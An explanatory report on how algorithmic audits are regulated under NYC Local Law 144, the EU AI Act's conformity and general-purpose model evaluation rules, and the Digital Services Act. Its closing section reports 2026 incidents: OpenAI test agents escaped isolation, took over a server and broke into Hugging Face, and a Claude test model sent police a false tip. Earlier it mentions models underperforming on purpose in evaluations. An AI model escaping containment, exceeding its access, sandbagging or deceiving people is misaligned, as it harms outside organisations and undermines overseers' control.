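New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, requires outside bias audits of hiring software. It was the first law in the world to require independent bias audits of commercial algorithms. It sets no limit on the results and leaves employers to decide whether they need an audit, whereas Gujarat's regulator knew which plants had to report and the law there set a limit for the auditor's readings. State auditors and two groups of researchers have examined how Local Law 144 works in practice.

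### Who must obtain an audit

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) bars employers from using a covered tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Most employers that use hiring software rent it from a vendor, but the law puts these duties on the employer, mainly because the city has little power over software companies based elsewhere.

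A tool is covered if it produces a score, ranking or recommendation and the employer relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. For example, an employer needs an audit if it gives a software score 40 per cent of the weight in its decision and two other factors 30 per cent each. If it cuts the score to 30 per cent and raises one of the other factors to 40, it probably doesn't need one, although the same software is scoring the same applicants.

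SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, reports that the city first meant the law to cover most hiring software but narrowed its scope late in the drafting.

The auditor must be capable of impartial judgement. They cannot have helped to build, distribute or use the tool, and they cannot work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. But the employer can choose and pay the auditor, an auditee-pays arrangement. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, says in its FAQ *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the city does not license auditors or keep a list of approved ones.

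An employer that breaks the law faces a civil penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day an employer uses an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation.

### The impact ratio

The auditor has to calculate how often the tool selects people from each group, and then divide each group's rate by the rate of the group selected most often. The result is called the impact ratio. If a tool selects 30 of 100 men and 18 of 100 women for interview, the published summary would include these figures:

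| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 30 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 100 | 18 | 18% | 0.60 |

The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Hispanic women. Age and disability are not included.

A ratio of 0.60 is well below the four-fifths guideline, a rule of thumb from US employment law. Under it, investigators treat a selection rate below 80 per cent of the highest group's as a possible sign of unlawful discrimination and look further. The tool in the example would have needed to select 24 women to reach 0.80. The ratio alone cannot prove discrimination or rule it out.

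Local Law 144 does not include the guideline or set any pass mark of its own. The employer in the example could publish its 0.60 and keep using the tool without breaking this law. The department confirms in its guidance that employers don't have to take any particular action after a bad result, though it reminds them that other laws prohibit discrimination.

The rules also let an employer rely on an audit that pools data from several users of the same tool, if it has contributed its own data. Suppose the employer in the example joins a pool with others that together selected 30 per cent of their 900 male applicants and 30 per cent of their 900 female applicants. The pool then contains 1,000 men, of whom 300 were selected, and 1,000 women, of whom 288 were selected, so the ratio rises from 0.60 to 0.96. Pooling has a legitimate purpose, because small samples are unreliable. In the city's own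 example, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss bias at the top of the ranking. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1.00, even if the ten highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those ten.

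### 391 employers and 18 audits

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for the audits in the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began. The students searched as determined job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its pages on job sites. Across 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

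The study can't show whether the 95 per cent of employers with no audit on their websites broke the law. They might not use hiring software, might use it in a way the law does not cover, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases like these, where an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has done anything wrong. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

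The sample also consisted mainly of companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates, along with large providers of internships, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants.

Only 13 of the 18 reports were distinct, because several employers had posted the same report as their vendor. The published results looked very good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the distinct reports below 0.8. But employers had left out about a fifth of the ratios under a rule that lets auditors exclude any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. Most of the missing ratios were for indigenous groups.

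For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Some of them said that many hiring tools, and perhaps most, would have ratios below 0.8. Several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The interviews were too few to establish how common this was, but withholding would explain why nearly all the published ratios were good. Wright and colleagues also found that one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories. They could not find out why, and the employer may have stopped using the tool.

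### Why publishing nothing could be the safer choice

An employer that publishes a bad ratio hands evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may therefore advise clients to break the city's law instead. The fines are not trivial on paper. At $1,500 a day, an employer that used an unaudited tool all year could owe $547,500. By comparison, the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a federal case over software that screened out older applicants. (An audit under Local Law 144 would not have tested for that, because it does not cover age.)

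But a fine deters an employer only if the chance of receiving it is high enough. Suppose the employer with the ratio of 0.60 thinks that publishing it would raise the chance of a $1 million legal bill by three percentage points. Publishing would then cost the employer $30,000 on average. Staying silent for a year would cost more only if the chance of the maximum fine were above about 5.5 per cent, and a smaller fine would have to be more likely. These figures are invented, but the real chance of a fine seems to have been very low. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaint to the department under the law when they wrote.

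An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.95 has much less to fear from publishing and may even gain some good publicity. The public therefore sees mostly good results, regardless of how the tools perform overall.

A New York employer can commission an accurate audit and leave it unpublished if the result is bad, so it does not need a dishonest auditor, unlike the polluting plants in Gujarat. Randomly assigning auditors and back-checking their work would make the audits more trustworthy, but would not make employers commission or publish them.

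The audit reports gave job seekers little help in avoiding biased tools, though the law's designers had hoped that applicants would put pressure on employers this way. The students clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average without finding what they were looking for, and Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports explained enough to guide an applicant's decision. Applicants also could not compare the software's ratios with those of human recruiters, who may be more biased, because employers do not have to publish figures for them.

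### What the auditors had to work with

The calculation is simple, but auditors often had trouble getting the data for it. The vendor usually holds the records, and Local Law 144 does not require vendors to share them. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that vendors were among the biggest obstacles to compliance, and that the auditor's firm had to be "kind of aggressive" to get what it needed. Others said that confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers made the data harder to get.

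Employers' own records had gaps too. One employer had no data on applicants' gender, so it assumed an even split because the national population is about half male. An impact ratio calculated from that assumption would be useless for judging the tool. Auditors also described guessing race or gender from names, which the city prohibits.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules largely let auditors decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor who wanted to please a client could exploit this. One interviewee said it would be very easy to pick rows of data that "would give stellar results", but that their firm would never do it. Another said that some clients shared little data at first and gave full access only after early results suggested a problem. More data can correct a false alarm, but providing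 it only after a bad result gives the client another chance at a favorable one.

The auditors disagreed about what independence required. Many had audited companies they already had a relationship with. Some advised clients on how to reduce the bias they found, while others thought an auditor should only measure it. Two pointed out that the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. New York's rules do not mention consulting. Some employers had used another department of their own company as the auditor, which the rules do not allow.

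### How the city looked for violations

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written by Timko and Schmidt for a consultancy that advises employers on the law, gives a fuller account.

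The department relied mostly on complaints, so the Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's public helpline. Most of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. Even if every call had reached the department, it would have received few complaints, because applicants rarely know whether software has scored them or whether the employer needed an audit.

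The Comptroller's staff also re-examined 32 companies whose audits the department had already reviewed. They found 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data used and the way employers had posted the results. The department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit, and so had made some effort to comply. The sample excluded employers that had not published one, among whom the most serious violations would probably be found.

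Wright and colleagues had blamed the law, which they read as giving the department no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller concluded that the department could look for violations on its own initiative but rarely did. If the Comptroller is right, the city could have enforced the law much better without amending it.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak, since a department that doesn't look for violations and is hard to reach will see little evidence of them. The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised better tracking of complaints, closer review of audits and more help from the city's technology office. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process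 for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to investigate all of the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

The audit process broke down at the reporting stage. Some employers had their tools tested, but the findings went only to them, and they could keep the results from everyone else. The department received no copy, and the city kept no central register that would have shown which audits were missing. The problem was made worse because the law attached no consequence to a bad ratio and the department rarely penalized employers that published nothing.

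Wright and colleagues propose several repairs. The city could define covered tools by their purpose, so that employers could not escape the law by adjusting the weight they give a score. It could also collect the reports in a central register and set a minimum ratio. Some protection from lawsuits would make employers less afraid to publish. The new definition and the register seem the most urgent, because a minimum ratio achieves little while employers can avoid revealing theirs. The register would work better if employers that consider themselves exempt had to file a short statement explaining why. The department could then check a sample of the statements and treat filing neither a report nor a statement as a violation.

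### The case for a flawed first law

An auditor interviewed by Groves and colleagues compared Local Law 144 to a "first pancake", which always comes out badly but has to be made before the others. Before 2023, companies had little reason to buy a bias audit, and few people had done one for a regulator. The law gave auditors paying customers. Practitioners also used the law to develop detailed criteria for judging whether a tool complies, which they published in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024). In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino describe software that their audit firm built to run the required tests, and the problems they had with data and metrics. Other cities and states can learn from this work without repeating it.

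Auditors also said the process changed some clients. One compared it to the stages of grief, saying clients first insisted they must have sent the wrong data, then despaired, and eventually accepted the result. Some then improved their records or discussed for the first time what their software was doing. Wright and colleagues, who are otherwise critical, think this is the most likely way the law could do some good. An employer that measures its tool and fixes it privately helps its applicants even if it never publishes the audit.

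Other employers stopped using the software. One told Wright and colleagues that it had dropped such tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. That reduces bias from software in the city, but whether hiring became fairer depends on the unaudited decisions of the people who replaced it.

The defence is reasonable but limited. The law helped create an auditing profession, but one with a built-in conflict of interest, since some firms told Groves and colleagues that advising clients paid better than auditing them. Nobody has been able to measure whether the law reduced discrimination, because the published ratios come from the employers most willing to reveal them.

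The city has become more interested in enforcement since the Comptroller's review. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department in early 2026. In the autumn he set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) warns the law firm's clients that the department also has more money and staff and a new division for research and analytics, and advises them to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. The extra resources weaken the department's main excuse for waiting for complaints. They would make the most difference if the department used them to question employers that have published nothing, which it declined to do in 2025.

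## The European Union: self-assessment, outside audit and state inspection in one legal system

New York City requires employers to commission outside audits of hiring software. The European Union combines outside audits with self-assessment by companies and inspections by officials. The checks a company faces depend mainly on what it makes. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers AI systems that could endanger people's safety or rights, and the most advanced general-purpose models. The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 covers online platforms, including the algorithms that choose what users see. Both laws place most of the duties on the "provider", which for an AI system is usually its developer.

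| What the law covers | Who checks | Who picks the checker | Who receives the findings | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI in fields such as hiring and credit | The provider's own staff | The provider | The provider; authorities on request | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Some biometric systems and many AI medical devices | A notified body | Usually the provider, from a list of designated bodies | The provider, which needs the certificate to sell | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
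| The most advanced general-purpose models | The provider, outside evaluators and the Commission's AI Office | The provider picks the outside evaluators | The AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| The largest platforms and search engines | An outside auditing firm, and the Commission | The platform picks the auditor | The regulators and the public | 6% of turnover |

The maximum fine under the AI Act is normally the higher of the two amounts. The fines in the top two rows are for breaches of the high-risk rules, which do not apply yet.

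### High-risk systems that providers assess themselves

The AI Act lists eight fields in which an AI system can count as high-risk: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable training data, keep logs and make human oversight possible, among other duties. Article 43 determines who checks compliance. Under its original wording, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 43* and since amended, only biometric systems can need an outside assessor, while providers in the other seven fields assess themselves under a procedure called internal control.

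Suppose Dunmore wants to sell European employers a tool that ranks job applicants. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the procedure Dunmore would follow. Its staff verify that the company's quality management system meets the Act's rules, compare the tool's technical documentation with the legal requirements, and confirm that the tool's design process and monitoring plan match the documentation. Dunmore then signs a declaration of conformity and can start selling. Nobody outside the company has to read the file before the tool goes on sale, though authorities may ask for it later.

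A New York employer using the same tool would need an independent auditor. The European rules are still stricter in some respects, because they cover data, documentation and oversight as well as how often a tool selects people from different groups. They also place the main duties on the vendor, which holds the records that New York's auditors struggled to obtain.

Dunmore's duties continue after the sale. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its life, following a written plan. Article 73 requires them to report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread breach or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool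 could qualify.

The reporting deadline depends on when the provider learns of an incident, so on its own it would reward providers for not looking for incidents. The monitoring duty counters this by making failure to look an offence as well. But Dunmore writes its own monitoring plan, and much of the data it needs belongs to the employers who use the tool. A slight bias towards one group of applicants is also harder to notice than a crash or a death, and may go undetected for years.

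Internal control therefore gives Dunmore a stronger incentive to keep its documents in order than to search hard for faults. In the deterrence model, its staff are likely to find a problem but have little reason to report it outside the company unless it causes a serious incident, so deterrence depends almost entirely on how often the authorities check.

Suppose an authority examines one in 200 self-assessed systems a year and always detects a sham assessment. At the maximum fine of €15 million, the expected penalty for a sham is €75,000 a year, probably enough to make an honest assessment worthwhile. If the authority typically fines offenders €200,000, the expected penalty falls to €1,000 a year. Apart from the maximum fine, these figures are invented, and no real ones will exist until the rules apply.

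### When a notified body has to look

A provider of a biometric system can choose internal control only if it has fully applied either the relevant harmonised standards (detailed technical rules written by Europe's standards organisations) or common specifications issued by the Commission. If neither exists, or the provider has followed the standards only in part, a notified body must assess the system. Companies that want to avoid this outside assessment have a reason to follow the standards in full.

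AI in a regulated product goes through the assessment procedure for that product. For instance, the medical-device rules may already require a notified body to assess diagnostic software, and the same body then also checks the AI requirements. If the product law lets a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by following standards, the manufacturer can do so only if it has also followed standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

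The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, according to the European Commission's *Annex VII*. It can inspect the data used to train and test the system. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, the notified body can run its own, and as a last resort it can demand access to the trained model and its parameters. A passing system receives a certificate, and the notified body returns for periodic audits. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but a system that continues to learn after sale can change in ways the provider specified at the start without one.

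A provider that needs a certificate from a notified body and fails to get one can't legally sell the system. New York's bias audits carry no such consequence. But the provider may choose any suitable notified body and pays for the assessment, so a lenient body could attract business, as lenient auditors did in Gujarat. The Act bars notified bodies from consultancy work that would compromise their independence. Member states can also withdraw a body's designation, but Gujarat's regulator had a similar power over auditors, and some were still lenient.

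A public authority acts as the notified body for systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use and for those meant for EU institutions, so providers of these systems cannot choose among notified bodies.

A breast implant scandal exposed the weakness of the notified-body system. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled implants with cheap industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, certified its quality system. The company knew when inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that the rules then in force did not generally require notified bodies to make unannounced visits or test the implants, but did require them to act on signs of a problem. New medical-device rules adopted that year made unannounced audits compulsory. The AI Act requires periodic audits but does not require them to be unannounced.

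### Why the EU relies so heavily on self-assessment

For decades, European product law has let manufacturers assess many ordinary products themselves, while requiring outside assessment by notified bodies for riskier ones. The AI Act's preamble extends this approach to AI. It says that certifiers have experience with product safety but not with the different risks of AI in areas such as hiring and credit, so outside assessment should be limited "at least in an initial phase".

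The most persuasive reason for letting providers assess their own systems is the limited capacity of outside assessors. In 2023 the EU postponed deadlines under its medical-device rules, partly because there were too few notified bodies to certify everything in time. Requiring the same kind of organisation to assess every hiring tool and credit-scoring system could have caused a similar backlog. Article 43 lets the Commission extend outside assessment to the other seven fields later, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

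The argument from cost is weaker. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that verifying a high-risk system worth about €170,000 would cost the supplier €3,000 to €7,500, or roughly 2 to 4 per cent of the system's price. This is a burden for a small company with thin margins, but it is modest for a system that might reject thousands of job applicants.

Critics object that the company has an interest in passing its own system. The US agency NTIA thinks self-assessment is unlikely to be enough, and quotes a commenter who called it "a clear conflict of interest" for developers to certify their own software.

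The product-safety tradition also fits AI imperfectly. A manufacturer can usually test a kettle against a precise electrical standard, and customers will notice a dangerous fault. Standards for AI are newer and depend more on judgement, and a rejected applicant rarely learns why. Self-assessment is a reasonable way to start when there are too few assessors, but it needs authorities that spot-check the results. Many member states have been slow to set these up. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight had told the Commission which office would be their single contact point for market surveillance, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report by 高 (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

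The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that the law firm Cooley dates to 27 July 2026, gave the authorities more time by postponing the high-risk rules days before most of them were due to apply. The rules will now apply to the eight listed fields from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review, and to AI embedded in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. Until 2 December 2027, the AI Act does not require Dunmore to assess its hiring tool, though EU discrimination and data-protection law still applies to the tool.

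### The evaluation duty for the most advanced models

The rules for general-purpose models were not postponed. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Act currently presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of the computing used. CSET says that under Article 55, providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

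The article gives little detail on how to do any of this. A Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published in July 2025, supplies much of it. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. The Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", so CSET goes too far when it describes signatories as presumed to comply.

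If Dunmore signed the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), its testers would have to work as hard to draw out the chatbot's dangerous abilities as the people likely to misuse it, and guard against the model underperforming on purpose. They would also have to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which a law limited to checking developers' claims would not require.

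Dunmore would still decide how much risk is acceptable. The Code requires it to define measurable risk levels in advance, justify them and add a safety margin. If the chatbot's risks were unacceptable by Dunmore's own criteria, the company could not release it without further safeguards and a new assessment. These rules would make it harder for managers to loosen the criteria after seeing the results, but they could still choose lenient criteria at the start.

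Before release, Dunmore would send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, a report explaining why the risks are acceptable. The report must include all relevant evaluation results and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more. Officials can use the samples to check whether the testers asked serious questions and scored the answers fairly, but they could not tell from the samples alone whether Dunmore had run other tests and left them out.

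Even so, the regulator receives a report on every new model, whatever the results, so someone with the power to respond is more likely to learn of a problem.

### When a provider may do without outside evaluators

Article 55 does not explicitly require the evaluator to come from outside the company. The Code's first draft, quoted by the technology news site The Decoder, called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by the AI Office and suitable third parties. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2504080025*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objected that the Act allows either internal or external testing and argued that outside assessment should be voluntary. The Act's preamble supports the submission's reading of the Act, since it mentions both kinds of testing as options.

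The final Code still requires outside evaluation, with two exceptions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a signatory can do without independent evaluators if its model is as safe as one already shown to be acceptable, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts.

To use the safety exception, Dunmore would have to compare the new model with a reference model that it knows well and has no reason to think unacceptable. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. Dunmore also must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any other difference that would make it more dangerous. The exception could cover a cheaper, slightly weaker version of an existing chatbot,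 but not a new flagship model that is much better at biology.

The exception is sensible because it concentrates scarce evaluators on the models that advance the frontier. But Dunmore runs the benchmarks and makes the comparison itself, so a company that wanted to avoid outside evaluators would have a reason to use weak prompts when testing for similarity. The AI Office receives the justification and can challenge it.

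The exception for a failed search is riskier. Few organisations can test frontier models, and their staff may be busy before a launch. Dunmore could start looking late, offer unattractive terms and then report that nobody suitable was available. How much the exception weakens the rule depends on what the AI Office accepts as a reasonable effort.

The Code also requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their models after release. This covers the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the model's written reasoning where it exists. The exception for similarly safe models applies here too. The company selects the evaluators by criteria it publishes. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's rules on matters such as user data and disclosure, and it normally cannot delay publication of their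 findings by more than 30 business days. These protections matter because testing without permission has been risky for outside researchers.

Developers usually select their own outside evaluators, so the AI Office is trying to define independence more precisely. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a proposal that the office presented to 19 expert organisations in July 2026. The office would score evaluators on their qualifications and on their freedom from the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence. A public score could help stop lenient evaluators from winning more work, because developers would have to explain why they chose a poorly rated one. Under the proposal, the developer would still choose the evaluator and usually pay for the evaluation.

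The AI Office is also considering the use of "embedded" evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published in November 2026, invites experts to a workshop on the subject in January 2027. In the deterrence model, the best arrangement is an outsider who knows what the internal team knows, and embedded evaluators would come close to that. They would also spend months among the people they were judging, and the office is asking whether they should rotate and have to wait before changing jobs.

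### State inspection by the AI Office

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if the Office needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Their access can extend to the source code. The Commission can then order a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

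Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, explains that refusing access to a model is itself punishable. The Commission had previously spent months waiting for access to Mythos, an advanced Anthropic model. A company that kept evaluators out because it expected a bad evaluation would now risk a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

A panel of independent scientists can prompt an inspection. Its members can vote by simple majority to send the Commission an alert about a model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The AI Office also takes complaints from the public, confidential reports from whistleblowers and reports from companies that build on others' models, so it does not have to rely on what providers disclose.

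The AI Office has a small staff for its work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, fewer than the 45 in the American office that oversaw Boeing. Earlier in 2026, Pisonero Hernández reported in Agence Europe that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 in the safety unit. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, they urged the Commission to pay technical experts more and recruit them faster, as the UK AI Security Institute had done.

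They also expected only five to 15 companies to fall under the systemic-risk rules, which makes the shortage less severe than it sounds. Thirty-six people could closely examine a handful of models, but not the hundreds that the drafters feared the computing threshold would come to cover if it stayed where it was.

The office used its new powers within weeks. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers. Companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes requests about cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

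OpenAI and Anthropic drew particular attention because their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests that summer. On 11 September a Commission spokesman warned that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

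Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson who would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had announced no fine for either company by then.

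The Act may not cover what happened, because it exempts research, testing and development carried out before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether that exemption extends to models that escape from a test. Lawyers who doubt the Commission's case can point to the exemption's plain wording. In the Commission's favour, Article 55 requires providers to address risks that arise from a model's development as well as its use, and the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A test that reaches other companies' computers arguably takes place in real-world conditions, even if nobody intended it to.

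If the exemption applies, a developer faces strict duties for the model it sells but few duties under the AI Act for a more capable model that it uses only internally. It would then have more reason to invest in checks shortly before release than in containing its models during development.

If Dunmore had a yearly turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine of 3 per cent would be €60 million. Suppose that launching without a proper evaluation would earn it €10 million. The maximum fine would then deter Dunmore only if the chance of paying it were above about 17 per cent. The reports that reach the AI Office before each release make a chance that high plausible, but only if the office reads them critically and the Commission is willing to impose heavy fines. The threat of US tariffs, which Stan also mentions, could make the Commission hesitate to fine American companies.

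### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

Article 37 of the DSA requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at their own expense. The auditor checks whether the platform has met its duties under the law, several of which concern the recommender systems that select which posts or videos people see. A platform must explain the main factors behind its recommendations, offer at least one option that is not based on profiling, and assess whether its algorithms create risks such as harm to children or the spread of illegal content.

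The platform chooses and pays the auditor, so this is an auditee-pays arrangement. To protect the auditor's independence, Article 37 imposes three main conditions:

- The firm must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards.
- It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.
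- Its fee may not depend on the result.

The ban on related services is stricter than anything in New York's rules, but the ten-year limit on auditing the same platform is loose. A firm at the start of a ten-year relationship could lose a lot of future business by displeasing the platform, even if this year's fee is fixed. Gujarat's auditors had to change clients after three years and still falsified their reports.

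The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer the auditor's questions. For each duty, the auditor gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and then an overall opinion in the same terms. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that breached one minor duty out of 80 would therefore receive the same overall opinion as one that breached 40. This makes the conclusions on individual duties much more informative than a count of negative overall opinions, which shows little about how platforms compare.

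If the opinion is anything other than positive, the auditor recommends specific changes. The platform has one month to adopt a report describing how it will make them, or to justify doing something else. The Commission and a national regulator receive the documents, and the platform must publish them within three months of receiving the audit, though it can remove confidential material. Unlike an employer in New York, a platform cannot legally withhold a bad audit, because the regulators know which platforms owe a report and when.

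A negative audit opinion gives the Commission evidence but does not automatically lead to a fine. The Commission decides whether to open its own case, in which it can order access to the platform's algorithms, inspect its premises and impose a fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. The platform therefore has an incentive to fix the faults its auditor is likely to find, but also to hire a less rigorous auditor.

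The Commission's case against X, formerly Twitter, shows that state inspection can produce findings before the yearly audits are published. The Commission opened the case in December 2023 and published preliminary findings in July 2024, four months before any platform published its audit. It found that X's paid blue checkmark deceived users, that its advertisement archive could not be properly searched, and that it obstructed researchers' access to public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for these breaches, its first fine under the DSA.

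All three duties fall within the scope of the yearly audit, so in principle anyone can compare an auditor's conclusions with the Commission's. But X is a poor test of auditors' honesty, because an auditor finishing its report after July 2024 already knew the Commission's provisional view and had a reputational reason to agree with it. A fairer test would use duties that the auditor had cleared before the Commission took any public interest in them.

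The Commission could run that test deliberately. It can appoint outside experts to help it examine a platform's algorithms, and can demand information from the auditing firms. If it repeated a random, unannounced sample of each auditor's tests every year, its checks would be close to Gujarat's back-checks. It could compare results for many of the tests, such as those of whether a feed with profiling switched off really ignores a user's history. The method would work less well for matters of judgement, such as whether a platform had done enough to protect children.

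## OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026: what company and outside investigations found

One of the incidents that prompted the AI Office's requests happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and data. (An agent is an AI system that works through long tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser.) The same month, a Claude model that Anthropic was testing sent a police department a false tip about an unsolved murder. OpenAI investigated the break-in and let three outside researchers examine part of it, while Anthropic published the results of an internal investigation.

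### The warnings OpenAI had

To measure how well its models could exploit software flaws, OpenAI switched off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from one another. Most of the agents involved in the break-in ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent.

OpenAI had several warnings, according to the technical report it published on 26 August. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents in a cybersecurity test. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, after an internal server failed, staff discovered that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server with tighter restrictions and resumed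 testing on 7 July. The managers responsible for incidents did not yet understand how much the agents were communicating or why it mattered.

The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Over the next two days they ran commands on 41 of its servers and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face cut them off, and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data.

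On 20 July, while following up a separate alert about its own systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already done so. Hugging Face had therefore noticed the attack before OpenAI, which recognised its own part in it a week after it ended.

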